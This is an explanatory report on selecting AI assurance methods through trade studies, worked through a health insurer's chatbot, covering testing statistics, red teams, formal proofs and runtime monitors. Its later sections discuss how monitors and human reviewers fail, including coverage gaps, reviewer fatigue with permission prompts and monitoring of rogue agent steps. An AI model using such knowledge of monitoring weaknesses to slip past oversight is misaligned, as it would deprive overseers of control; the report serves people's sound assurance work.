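# Choosing AI assurance methods by trade study: safety, performance, policy obligations and feasibility

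## What an AI assurance method is and what a trade study does

An AI assurance method is a procedure for producing evidence that an AI system has the properties its use requires, or for maintaining those properties while the system runs. Examples include testing, monitoring and auditing. A trade study is a structured comparison of options against several criteria that may conflict, and it ends in a recorded choice. Engineers have long used trade studies to choose designs, components and products, and an organisation can use one to decide which evidence about an AI system is worth gathering.

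Suppose a health insurer plans to open a chatbot to its members in eight weeks. The chatbot answers questions about cover, and the team worries most that an answer will discourage a sick person from seeking urgent care. The team already runs some basic tests and has money for one more measure: a benchmark suite, a red team, a runtime monitor or an outside audit. Any of the four would help, but they differ in price, in how soon results arrive, in whether they slow the chatbot down and in whether a regulator would accept the outcome, so the team can't rank them on a single scale.

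### Assurance and its main methods

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has the properties its use requires. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them very rarely. "Rarely" here means a number, such as once in a million demands, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to work. Under this definition, a more reliable model counts as assured only if someone also justifies a bound on how often it fails.

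*The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, defines assurance more broadly, as the discovery, assessment and management of risk over a system's whole life, for the benefit of its stakeholders. It sorts the requirements in about 50 existing frameworks and reports into 11 categories and 66 specific needs, from accuracy to consent, and notes that the goals of assurance can conflict with one another. The MITRE definition is useful for seeing how many properties people may care about, but the narrower one works better for choosing a method because the team has to name a claim that evidence could support or refute.

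Benchmark testing runs a system on a fixed set of inputs and applies a scoring rule to produce a score, such as the share of 2,000 insurance questions that the chatbot answers correctly. The test is easy to repeat after every change to the system, but it covers only the situations its designers thought to include.

In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries or difficult users to find a system's failures. They need access to the system, a description of the harms that matter and a budget of hours or attempts. They report specific failures and the inputs that caused them, but seldom estimate how often ordinary users would encounter those failures.

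Formal verification starts from a mathematical description of a system and a property. It produces either a proof that the property holds for every input the description covers, or a counterexample. Bloomfield and Rushby think machine-learned components cannot currently be understood well enough for this kind of rigour, and they call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. Formal verification is more likely to be used on the conventional code around a model.

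Runtime monitoring uses software to check a system's inputs, outputs or internal states while the system is in use. It takes in live traffic and produces alarms, blocked answers and logs. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards of this type because engineers may be able to assure a simple guard even when nobody can assure the model behind it. They also acknowledge a weakness, which is that a guard that has to perceive its surroundings often needs machine learning itself. The same is likely true of a guard that has to understand a member's description of chest pain.

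Human oversight lets a person review, approve or override what the system does. The reviewer needs the output and enough context and time to judge it. The reviewer produces approvals, corrections and a record of both.

In an independent audit, someone who did not build the system examines documents, staff and sometimes the model against a stated standard. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, meets that standard.

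An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The evidence comes from the other methods, such as tests, monitoring and audits, and a reviewer can challenge each step of the argument. Because an assurance case depends on the other methods, it only partly competes with them.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks. Even if a team sees no failures, it needs about three million independent trials drawn from real use to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. Developers of the most critical computer-controlled systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands, which would take about three billion trials to confirm. If a system answers 2,000 benchmark questions without a failure, the team can conclude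 with the same confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 1 in 670, but only if the questions resemble what members will ask.

### The steps of a trade study

The trade study is the decision method that systems engineers use most, according to *Decision Management*, an entry by Chilli, Roedler and colleagues in an online reference work for the profession. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes its use at every stage of development, from comparing broad concepts at the start to choosing a hardware component or programming language near the end. Published versions divide the process differently, with nine steps in *The Trade Study Process* (Sabetto and Gately, 2021), but the main steps are the same. Engineers state the decision, set constraints and criteria, list the options, measure them, combine the measurements, test how sensitive the result is, and record it.

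NASA's *Decision Analysis*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, starts with understanding the decision, the desired outcome and who will decide. *Best Practices for the Analysis of Alternatives Process*, from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, is more explicit about who decides. It separates the team that does the analysis from the decision-maker who approves it and from the customer who has to carry out the result. The insurer could study which single addition to its existing tests would most raise justified confidence, before launch, that the chatbot does not discourage people from seeking urgent care. "Which assurance tool is best?" would be too vague to study.

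Next the team separates constraints, which an option must meet to stay in the comparison, from criteria, on which the remaining options differ by degree. Sabetto and Gately call these requirements and criteria, while NASA calls them mandatory and enhancing criteria. The *Capital Programming Guide* (2025) from OMB, the White House budget office, describes constraints as factors that "cannot be traded off" for a more cost-beneficial approach.

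The same quantity can be both a constraint and a criterion. In Sabetto and Gately's invented example of buying data processors, every product must run at 1.8 GHz or more. Product B runs at 1.9 GHz, so it meets the constraint, but it scores zero for speed because points start at 2 GHz. The insurer's launch date can work the same way. It rules out an audit that needs twelve weeks, however thorough, while a red team that reports in three weeks may deserve a higher score than one that reports in seven. If the team treats a legal duty as a criterion, a high score elsewhere can appear to compensate for breaking the law, and if it treats a preference as a constraint, it may reject the best option before measuring anything.

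The list of options should include doing nothing new. DoD's *Analysis of Alternatives* (2020), the US defence instruction for comparing options before a major weapons programme, requires one alternative for the status quo and enough others to explore the range of possible trades. It sets no minimum number, although people often cite three feasible alternatives. For assurance, the status quo is whatever testing the team already does, which is the baseline for judging whether a purchase adds value. OMB tells agencies to drop options they cannot afford but to keep them in the documentation, so that later readers can see why the agency dropped them.

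The next step is measurement. Sabetto and Gately accept a criterion only if the team can measure it with the means it has, whether by testing, observation, earlier data or analysis. DoD asks for figures on both what an option can do physically and what difference that makes to the mission. The distinction also suits AI assurance, where the first figure might be a monitor's catch rate on a laboratory test set and the second the fall in harmful answers that reach members, which is what the insurer cares about. Where several options look equal on paper, OMB suggests running them side by side in the operational environment for a while.

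Sabetto and Gately combine the measurements by converting them to points and weighting them. This is one of several scoring rules, each with its own defects. The team then checks whether the top-ranked option depends on debatable inputs. In the data-processor example, the analysts set each weight to zero in turn, and the same product comes first every time. Under NASA's sensible stopping rule, uncertainty matters to the analysis only if reducing it could change the ranking. If it could, or if the leading options are nearly tied, the recommendation should include all the close options and leave the final choice to the decision-maker.

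The record of a trade study covers the decision, the criteria, the options, the evaluation methods, the assumptions and uncertainties, and the final choice with its rationale. NASA lets the decision-maker choose a lower-scoring option but expects an explanation. It also says such a choice may mean the criteria did not capture something people cared about, in which case the team should revise them.

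All this takes time. DoD allows nine months for an analysis of alternatives. In November 2025 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, set out a plan in its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* to replace these analyses with experiments and demonstrations, because it holds that long studies delay the start of programmes. The department would still compare options by assessing commercial products and competing prototypes, but would put more effort into trials and less into documents. A trade study can also be small. NASA reserves formal analysis for decisions that are complex, uncertain, many-sided or contested among stakeholders, and accepts that smaller ones may take hours or days, with the report written afterwards if necessary.

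Comparability is a more awkward problem for assurance. Sabetto and Gately advise against a trade study when the options are too different to compare objectively, such as buying a ship or building a rocket. They would use a broader analysis of alternatives for that choice. A benchmark suite and an outside audit may be more like a ship and a rocket than two brands of processor. A team can narrow the decision to similar options, such as three competing monitors, or it can fix the claim and compare every option by how much it adds to confidence in that claim. The second approach keeps all four original options, but the result then depends heavily on how the claim is worded. Sabetto and Gately also allow an option to combine technology, process and people, so a monitor plus a reviewer for flagged conversations can count as one.

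### Four groups of criteria

NASA's typical trade study criteria are cost, schedule, risk, safety, mission success and supportability. For convenience, this report sorts the considerations for assurance methods into four groups: safety, performance, policy obligations and feasibility.

Safety gained is how much better a method finds or prevents harm than the baseline does. Its main measure is the detection rate, the share of real faults or harmful cases that the method finds.

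Performance kept is how much of the system's usefulness remains when the method is used. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 5% blocks or delays one harmless question in twenty, and a human reviewer may delay an answer by hours. Running an offline benchmark does not affect the live system's performance, but changes that engineers make in response to the results may affect it.

The criterion "policy obligations met" covers laws, contracts, sector rules and the organisation's own commitments. Many of these act as constraints, but others can be met to different degrees, as when a rule requires "appropriate" testing and the organisation must judge how much is enough. By default, OMB ranks projects by discounted benefits minus costs, but it lets explicit regulatory requirements override that ranking.

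A method is operationally feasible if the organisation has the money, time, access and skill to carry it out. For example, an auditor cannot use a technique that requires the model's weights if the insurer can reach the model only through a vendor's interface.

The groups are not independent. More hours of red teaming usually find more failures and always cost more, so a score that rewards detection and penalises price counts the extra hours twice, once in the method's favour and once against it. Sabetto and Gately warn about this problem, using processor speed and price as their example. They advise applying cost after the rest of the scoring, or rerunning the analysis with cost weighted at zero.

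### Evaluating a system and evaluating a method

The 66 needs that Ward and colleagues list, such as robustness, privacy and equity, describe AI systems and how organisations run them, so they are poor criteria for comparing assurance methods. The insurer wants a chatbot that is safe and a red team that can tell a safe chatbot from an unsafe one. People easily confuse evaluating a system with evaluating a method because both involve running the method on the system and looking at the result.

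Identical clean reports from two red teams can justify different levels of confidence. Suppose the team believes, before further testing, that there is an even chance of a serious fault in the chatbot. A strong red team would find such a fault nine times in ten, a weak one three times in ten, and neither reports faults that do not exist. With a prior probability p and a detection rate d, the chance that a fault remains after a clean report is p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p). A clean report from the strong red team therefore lowers the chance from 50% to about 9%, while one from the weak red team lowers it only to about 41%.

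A result about the system is only as informative as what the team knows about the method, and the team has to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the result. It can test the method on known problems, such as faults that engineers planted on purpose, and on known harmless cases to check for false alarms. If a vendor advertises that its monitor caught 300 dangerous conversations, for example, the team can't calculate a detection rate without also knowing how many the monitor missed.

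Trade studies are established practice in hardware and software design, but their use for choosing AI assurance methods is only beginning. No standard procedure exists under that name, so a team has to assemble one from systems engineering, AI evaluation research, law and audit practice. Data on the methods is the hardest part to obtain. In Sabetto and Gately's example, the analysts take processor speed from the manufacturer's specification and verify it by inspection. Red teams and audits seldom come with comparable descriptions, let alone a specification sheet, so a buyer who wants to know a method's detection rate will often have to measure it.

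## Stating the claim and screening the candidate methods

Before the insurer can compare a red team with a monitor, it has to say what it wants either of them to show. "The assistant is safe" is too vague, because people could look at the same bad answer and disagree about whether it counts against the claim. Evidence could support a claim that specifies a type of failure, the conditions of use, a rate and a degree of confidence, such as "When a member describes symptoms on our list of urgent conditions, the launch version of the chatbot discourages or delays care in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such conversations, and we are 95% confident of this."

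### Writing a claim that evidence can support

Two reviewers should be able to score the same answer the same way. They might disagree about "see your doctor on Monday" as a reply to chest pain, so the team should settle such cases before testing. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, separate verification, which compares a system's behaviour with its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification captures what people want. A machine-learned system usually has no explicit specification, because its behaviour comes from training data and a training objective, so the insurer has to write the part of the specification it intends to test.

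The conditions of use determine the denominator for the rate of dangerous answers. Suppose the insurer expects a million conversations a year, of which 20,000 mention urgent symptoms. A rate of 1 in 10,000 over all conversations would allow 100 dangerous answers a year, or 1 for every 200 urgent conversations. The same rate over urgent conversations alone would allow two. Kroll and Berzins describe a similar problem in a system that identifies aircraft parts. If most of the parts come from aeroplanes, the system could misidentify every helicopter part and still score well on average.

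The right unit for the rate depends on how the system can do harm. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest failures per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and failures per demand for an emergency shutdown system that acts only when called on. For flight controls, they prefer failures per flight because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. A per-demand rate suits a chatbot that answers one member at a time.

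The rate should be based on the total exposure. Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, but Littlewood and Strigini note that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The insurer's rate allows two dangerous answers a year. Its clinicians and managers, more than its test engineers, should judge whether two is tolerable.

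Confidence is a separate number from the rate. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, treats every requirement as a claim paired with the confidence that someone can justify in it. The same test can support a strict claim with little confidence or a looser claim with more, and a team that reports only the rate hides which it chose.

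### Shaw's field guide and credentials

Once the claim is written down, the team needs to know which methods can assess it and how well. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote at the FSE software engineering conference in July 2026, Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University argues that engineers should aim for enough confidence that software is fit for its purpose, since they can seldom prove it correct (Shaw, 2026). She says designers should select the properties that matter, decide how much confidence each one needs, and choose the most cost-effective set of techniques for getting it.

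She complains that nobody can do the last of these in a principled way, because software engineering has no consistent, comparable descriptions of its assurance techniques. These techniques address different properties, at different stages of development, with different degrees of rigour. The comparative data she can point to consists of small examples by practitioners, such as tables on a company blog.

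Shaw proposes an open-ended "field guide" that would describe every technique under the same headings, and she suggests eight headings. The table applies them to two of the insurer's options, with invented entries.

| Attribute | Benchmark of 2,000 questions | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Properties analysed | Accuracy, and harmful advice where questions mention symptoms | Harmful advice to confused, persistent or hostile users |
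| Information required | Questions and a scoring rule | Access to the chatbot and a description of the harms |
| Skill required | Clinical skill to write and score questions, little to rerun them | Clinical and adversarial skill throughout |
| Cost | Mostly at the start | Rises with every hour |
| Scalability | Easy to repeat after each change | Each round needs people again |
| Coverage | Situations the question writers thought of | Wherever the testers choose to look |
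| Confidence in results | A bound on the failure rate, if the questions resemble real use | Certainty that a failure exists, but no rate |
| Stage of development | Any working version | A version close to release |

Some of these attributes take numbers, while others allow only a ranking or a category. Shaw wants methods for AI in the same guide as everything else, although she thinks the statistical basis of generative AI limits engineers to probabilistic claims about its output. Her keynote contains no completed entries. Coverage and confidence would be the hardest headings to fill in, because both depend on the system and the test budget as well as the technique. A general entry for "red teaming", for example, could give at best a range for each.

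For the system itself, Shaw replaces the traditional specification with a "credential", a set of entries that each give an attribute, its value, the credibility of that value and its provenance (where the value came from). In her example, the attribute is latency, the delay before a system responds, which must be 10 milliseconds or less 90% of the time. A model's predicted distribution of delays and a benchmark result of 8 ± 2 milliseconds both have high credibility. Observation gives 9 ± 5 milliseconds with low credibility, and a human judge adds a warning about risky interactions with medium credibility. With the entries side by side, a reader can see that the benchmark result meets the limit but the range of observed delays goes above it.

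The value and credibility fields are easy to confuse. In the entry for the requirement, Shaw puts "90% of the time" in the credibility field, although it describes how often the limit must hold, not how sure anyone is that it does. The insurer should keep its 1 in 10,000 in the value field and its 95% in the credibility field. It could also add an entry for the benchmark, with no dangerous answers in 2,000 questions as the value and low credibility because staff invented the questions.

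Shaw thinks a designer with a field guide and a credential could ask one of two questions: "How much confidence can available resources get me?" or "What resources are needed for my required confidence?" The insurer is asking the first because its budget is fixed and it has eight weeks, while a nuclear operator with a fixed safety requirement would ask the second. Shaw expects designers to look for a good enough set of techniques rather than the best possible one. She deliberately leaves the selection procedure open, and a trade study is one option.

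### Several claims in one argument

Besides the claim about urgent care, the insurer will need to claim that the chatbot answers questions about cover correctly, protects members' records and complies with privacy law. Different departments often check these things separately. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, combines safety, security, performance and legal claims in one assurance case. The top claim is that the system, used within a defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life.

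The process has three phases. Developers first describe the system, divide the top claim into sub-claims, and decide what evidence each sub-claim needs and how people will review it. They then assess and improve the system until the relevant stakeholders accept the case. After release, they monitor the system and reassess it at intervals, after major changes, and when they discover new risks.

Kapusta and colleagues argue that separate reviews miss faults that cross departmental boundaries. A safety board might confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without considering that someone could feed its sensors a misleading image and make it move dangerously. Separate reviews also waste time, because developers repeat tests to produce slightly different reports for each office. For the insurer, separate reviews could miss a problem with a monitor that stores flagged conversations.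 The records would help the safety team find bad answers but would also create a new collection of sensitive health data. If the safety and privacy claims are in the same argument, the team can see both effects before it buys the monitor.

The framework sets no acceptable level of risk and prescribes few methods. A system counts as assured when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and accept the case for it. The same process can therefore be used for a logistics tool and an autonomous vehicle, but two organisations could follow it faithfully and accept very different evidence. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that practical use will need more detail. In a trade study, the framework is most useful for listing the claims and seeing which ones each method affects.

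### How many trials a claim needs

Once a claim contains a number, simple arithmetic can rule out some methods. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in a proportion p of urgent conversations, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli apply this formula to software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The highest failure rate compatible with n failure-free trials at 95% confidence is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p this rate is close to 3/n.

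The insurer's claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, fifteen times as many as the 2,000-question benchmark provides.

The chatbot is likely to pass such a test only if it is much more reliable than the claim requires. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance rises to 74%. The team could plan from the start to tolerate one failure, but it would then need about 47,000 trials. If the team repairs the fault and carries on counting, the earlier trials were of a different system. Littlewood and Strigini point out in their 1993 paper that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures gives confidence that it has not.

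The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are random draws from real use. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the test environment must reproduce the real one, the scoring must be correct and the future must resemble the past. Before launch the chatbot has no real users, so the insurer might sample questions from call-centre records and assume that members type much as they talk. Rewording each of 300 scenarios a hundred times would not produce 30,000 independent trials. Scoring errors also weaken the result. If an automated judge recognises only 70% of dangerous answers and flags none in 30,000 trials, the result supports a bound of about 1 in 7,000.

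For the most critical systems, the number of trials becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions, which means an average time to failure of about ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Repairing faults during testing does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in failure rates after each repair for six programs, and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

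Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what an observer should believe after a run without failures. If the observer starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). That chance is 1 in 2 for another run of the same length and 1 in 11 for a run ten times as long. They also show that further testing brings diminishing returns. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults early, and the remaining ones are rarer and harder to find.

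A chatbot is easier to test than a flight computer in that a team can run many conversations at once. Butler and Finelli assume that a system handles ten inputs a second and that testers can run it no faster than real time. They calculate that if it received only one input a month, and each took a tenth of a second to test, testing to the same reliability target would take about 16 days. At five seconds each and 100 at a time, three million chatbot conversations would take less than two days to run.

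Finding three million realistic conversations and judging the answers is harder. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test environment and the scoring then mattered more. They also rejected the fixed limits, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to their earlier paper. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing.

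### Prior evidence, architecture and narrower claims

A team that can't run enough trials may be able to use what it already knows. Bloomfield and Rushby describe one way to do this, called conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that a system contains no faults, and it runs for n hours without failing, they can expect another 10n hours without failure. Even under worst-case assumptions about the remaining 5%, the chance of a failure in those 10n hours is less than 4%, compared with about 91% for Littlewood and Strigini's observer who starts with no opinion.

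Engineers can repeat this step as experience accumulates, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. With that prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing could justify 100,000 hours of operation in the first year, and a first year without failures helps to justify the second. They report that the safety engineer Philip Koopman criticises bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it needs justified confidence from the start and that early users bear more risk, but they defend it because they consider the risk tolerable at every stage.

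In conventional software, the prior confidence comes from examining the design, but Bloomfield and Rushby rule this out for machine-learned components. A developer's track record is a weak substitute. By Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 calculation, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n projects should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong. It would be hard to justify 95% confidence that a language model has no faults, although that figure might be reasonable for a few lines of ordinary code that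 add an emergency number to every answer.

Changing the architecture can reduce how reliable any one component has to be. Under UK nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite, designers could not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed them towards separate protection systems. The insurer could use a monitor in a similar way. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in fewer than 1 in 500 urgent conversations, and the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 20 of those answers, a dangerous answer reaches a member in fewer than 1 in 10,000 urgent conversations. To support those two rates by the 3/n rule, the chatbot needs about 1,500 trials without a dangerous answer, and the monitor has to catch all of about 60 dangerous answers.

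The 60 answers have to be typical of the mistakes this chatbot makes. At a rate of 1 in 500, collecting them from natural conversations would take about 30,000 conversations, as many as the 30,000 trials the team hoped to avoid. The team can write the dangerous answers itself or take them from a weaker model, but it then has to argue that the monitor would do as well on real mistakes. The monitor might do worse on those. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, and an ambiguous description of chest pain might mislead both the chatbot and the monitor. Confidence also falls, because two bounds that each hold with 95% confidence are only guaranteed to hold together with 90% confidence.

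The insurer's remaining option is to claim less. It could open the chatbot to 5% of its members for one month and expect about 83 urgent conversations. A failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would keep the expected number of dangerous answers below 0.1, and demonstrating that rate takes only 3,000 trials without a failure. Alternatively, the chatbot could stop discussing symptoms and show a fixed message with an emergency number, in which case the claim would be about how reliably it recognises symptoms. Littlewood and Strigini accept looser requirements early in a system's life, provided that people treat this as a decision about acceptable risk and don't overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

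### What a formal proof covers

A proof does not depend on the number of trials, because it covers every case that its assumptions allow. Engineers can prove that a design has a property, such as never letting its processes block one another forever, or prove that the finished code is consistent with its specification. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a guaranteed response time. If requests never arrive closer together than a set interval, and the hardware does not fail, engineers can show that the system always answers within a maximum delay. They cannot guarantee this without those assumptions, so Kroll and Berzins suggest monitoring the assumptions during operation and warning staff when they no longer hold.

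A proof can't correct a wrong specification. Shaw retells a case, first described by the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor. The computer was required to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged after a fault. A fault occurred just after it had opened a valve to add more catalyst. The system engineers had meant variables such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean software values such as the valve setting. The reactor overheated. A proof that the code matched the programmers' reading would have succeeded without preventing the overheating.

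Data can also fall outside a proof. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. According to Shaw's paraphrase of the company's initial analysis, CrowdStrike had validated its code in February and had released only data the night before. Similarly, a proof about the code of the insurer's monitor would not cover a mistake in the monitor's list of urgent symptoms.

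Proofs can also contain errors. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce these errors, but not the mismatch between a formal description and the real world. In 2011 they complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, so a trade study has no general error rate to use for proofs. The insurer could reasonably try to prove that its software never shows an answer before the monitor has checked it, but it could not prove that its answers never discourage a sick person from seeking care, because discouragement has no exact mathematical definition.

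### Which candidates remain

The 2,000-question benchmark can't be the only new evidence for the original claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000. It could support the claim for the one-month pilot if it had another 1,000 questions and all 3,000 were drawn from call records. The red team can't support either rate, because it doesn't sample ordinary use. If its testers found a single failure, that would disprove "this never happens" but not "this happens less than once in 10,000 conversations". The red team can stay in the study if the insurer adds a different claim, for example that no known dangerous failure remains unrepaired after 200 hours of skilled searching.

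The monitor remains a candidate if the team can find a credible set of dangerous answers to test it on. An outside audit could check the sampling and scoring behind the insurer's own tests, if the budget and schedule allow, but it adds no trials unless the auditor runs some. The team should screen each method against the sub-claim it would support, because a method that can't support the whole claim may still supply a necessary part of the evidence. If nothing can support the claim within eight weeks, the insurer can loosen the claim, delay the launch or keep the chatbot from answering questions about symptoms, and it should record its choice and the reason.

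## Safety gained against performance lost

Each option that passes screening can support part of the insurer's claim, but the options burden members and staff to different degrees. To compare them, the team has to estimate how much harm each one would prevent and weigh that against what it would make worse.

### Expected harm averted

The harm that a method can be expected to avert is the product of five quantities:

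harm averted = N × b × d × h × a

N is the number of cases the method covers, b is the share of those cases that are harmful (the base rate), d is the detection rate, h is the average harm per case, and a is the chance that a person or an automatic rule acts on the alarm in time. The method prevents no harm if any of the five is zero.

Suppose the chatbot has 20,000 urgent conversations a year and would give a dangerous answer in 1 in 500 of them, or 40 a year. An assurance method prevents 40 × d × a of these, where d is the share it detects and a is the chance that detection leads to a block or a repair. A monitor that catches 95% and blocks them automatically prevents 38. For a red team, d is the share of dangerous answers that come from faults it finds, and a is the chance that engineers repair those faults. If d is 50% and a is 80%, the red team prevents 16. The figures are invented,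 but the same formula works for a test before launch and a monitor after it. A benchmark prevents harm only if a bad score would change something, such as the launch date.

N, the number of cases, should include only those that the method checks. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks, but checks only 90% of traffic, catches 85.5% overall. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap in coverage at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

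False alarms are the main performance loss. A method with false alarm rate f raises N × (1 − b) × f of them, and each one uses a reviewer's time or denies someone a good answer. The method also adds delay and computing costs to every case, harmful or not. Half a second added to each of a million requests comes to 139 hours of waiting. Few people would notice half a second, so a team might reasonably count this as zero, but a member with chest pain would notice an hour's wait for a human reviewer.

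Harm is difficult to put in the same unit as costs such as staff time, because a dangerous answer has no obvious price. The team can instead calculate the break-even value, the harm per case at which two options are equally good. Its clinicians then only have to judge whether the real harm is above or below that value.

### How the base rate changes the choice

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Monitor A detects 95% of harmful requests and has a false alarm rate of 1%. Monitor B detects 80% and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Staff spend three minutes reviewing each alarm.

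| Per day | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| Staff hours for review | 505 | 54 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of A's alarms are real because its false alarm rate, though low, applies to 999,900 harmless requests. A catches 15 more harmful requests than B and needs 451 more staff hours, or about 30 hours for each additional catch. A is the better choice if catching one more harmful request is worth more than 30 hours of reviewers' time, which is easier to accept for a request for help with a weapon than for a request for an insulting poem.

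This comparison assumes that the company can pay for all 505 hours of review, or about 63 people working eight hours each. With only 54 hours, reviewers get through about a tenth of A's alarms and find ten harmful requests, while B's reviewers find 80. A needs about 425 hours to match B, unless its scores rank the real cases near the top of the queue.

If the monitor blocks requests without review, users have some legitimate requests refused. Monitor A wrongly blocks about 9,000 more requests a day than monitor B and stops 15 more harmful ones. A is therefore better only if a harmful request does more than 600 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. The general break-even ratio is (1 − b)(f_A − f_B) / [b(d_A − d_B)].

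A higher base rate favours A. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, A would catch 1,500 more of them than B and would take 520 more staff hours, or about 21 minutes for each additional catch.

The insurer can raise the base rate of dangerous answers among the conversations it monitors by running the monitor only on those that mention urgent symptoms. Its million conversations a year include 40 dangerous answers, or 1 in 25,000, and a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The same rate would produce about 200 over the 20,000 urgent conversations. This approach depends on a filter that recognises urgent conversations reliably, because the monitor never checks the ones the filter misses.

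The insurer can also reduce the harm from each false alarm. If the monitor blocks a sound answer about chest pain and shows an error message, the block may itself delay care, but the member loses little if the monitor shows an emergency number instead.

A small test can't establish that a false alarm rate is low. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a classifier Anthropic developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration identified 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries in tests and raised no false alarms. By the 3/n rule, a test with no false alarms in 300 harmless cases would still be compatible with a rate of 1%, the same as monitor A's. A buyer would need about 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to show that a monitor's false alarm rate is as low as B's.

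### Whether anyone acts on an alarm

Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To find out whether people were paying attention, the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

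Testers also became less attentive as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was comparing its own product with human review. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people with more to lose might do better. The decline is still a reason for caution about any plan that relies on people to read a long stream of mostly harmless alarms.

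In the base-rate example, reviewers would see one real case in every 106 alarms from monitor A and one in every 13 or 14 from monitor B. If A's reviewers become more than 16% less likely than B's to act on a real alarm, A prevents less harm despite its higher detection rate.

In real use, Anthropic found that among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, which checks actions automatically. This comparison is closer than a detection rate to measuring harm averted. However, auto mode was still optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have differed in other ways.

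### Two-stage monitoring

A two-stage monitor runs a low-compute check on every case and a more compute-intensive check only on the cases that the first leaves uncertain. If the checks use c₁ and c₂ units of compute per case, and the first passes a share α of cases to the second, the monitor uses c₁ + αc₂ units per case on average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on similar monitors, traces the idea to an object-detection system from 2001.

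In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents, a fast check settled 74.2% of the agents' steps and passed the other 25.8% to a language model. If the fast check is counted as free, this cost about 74% less than sending every step to the language model. The share sent to the language model changed by less than two percentage points when the rate of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%, because it depended mainly on how complicated the harmless steps were.

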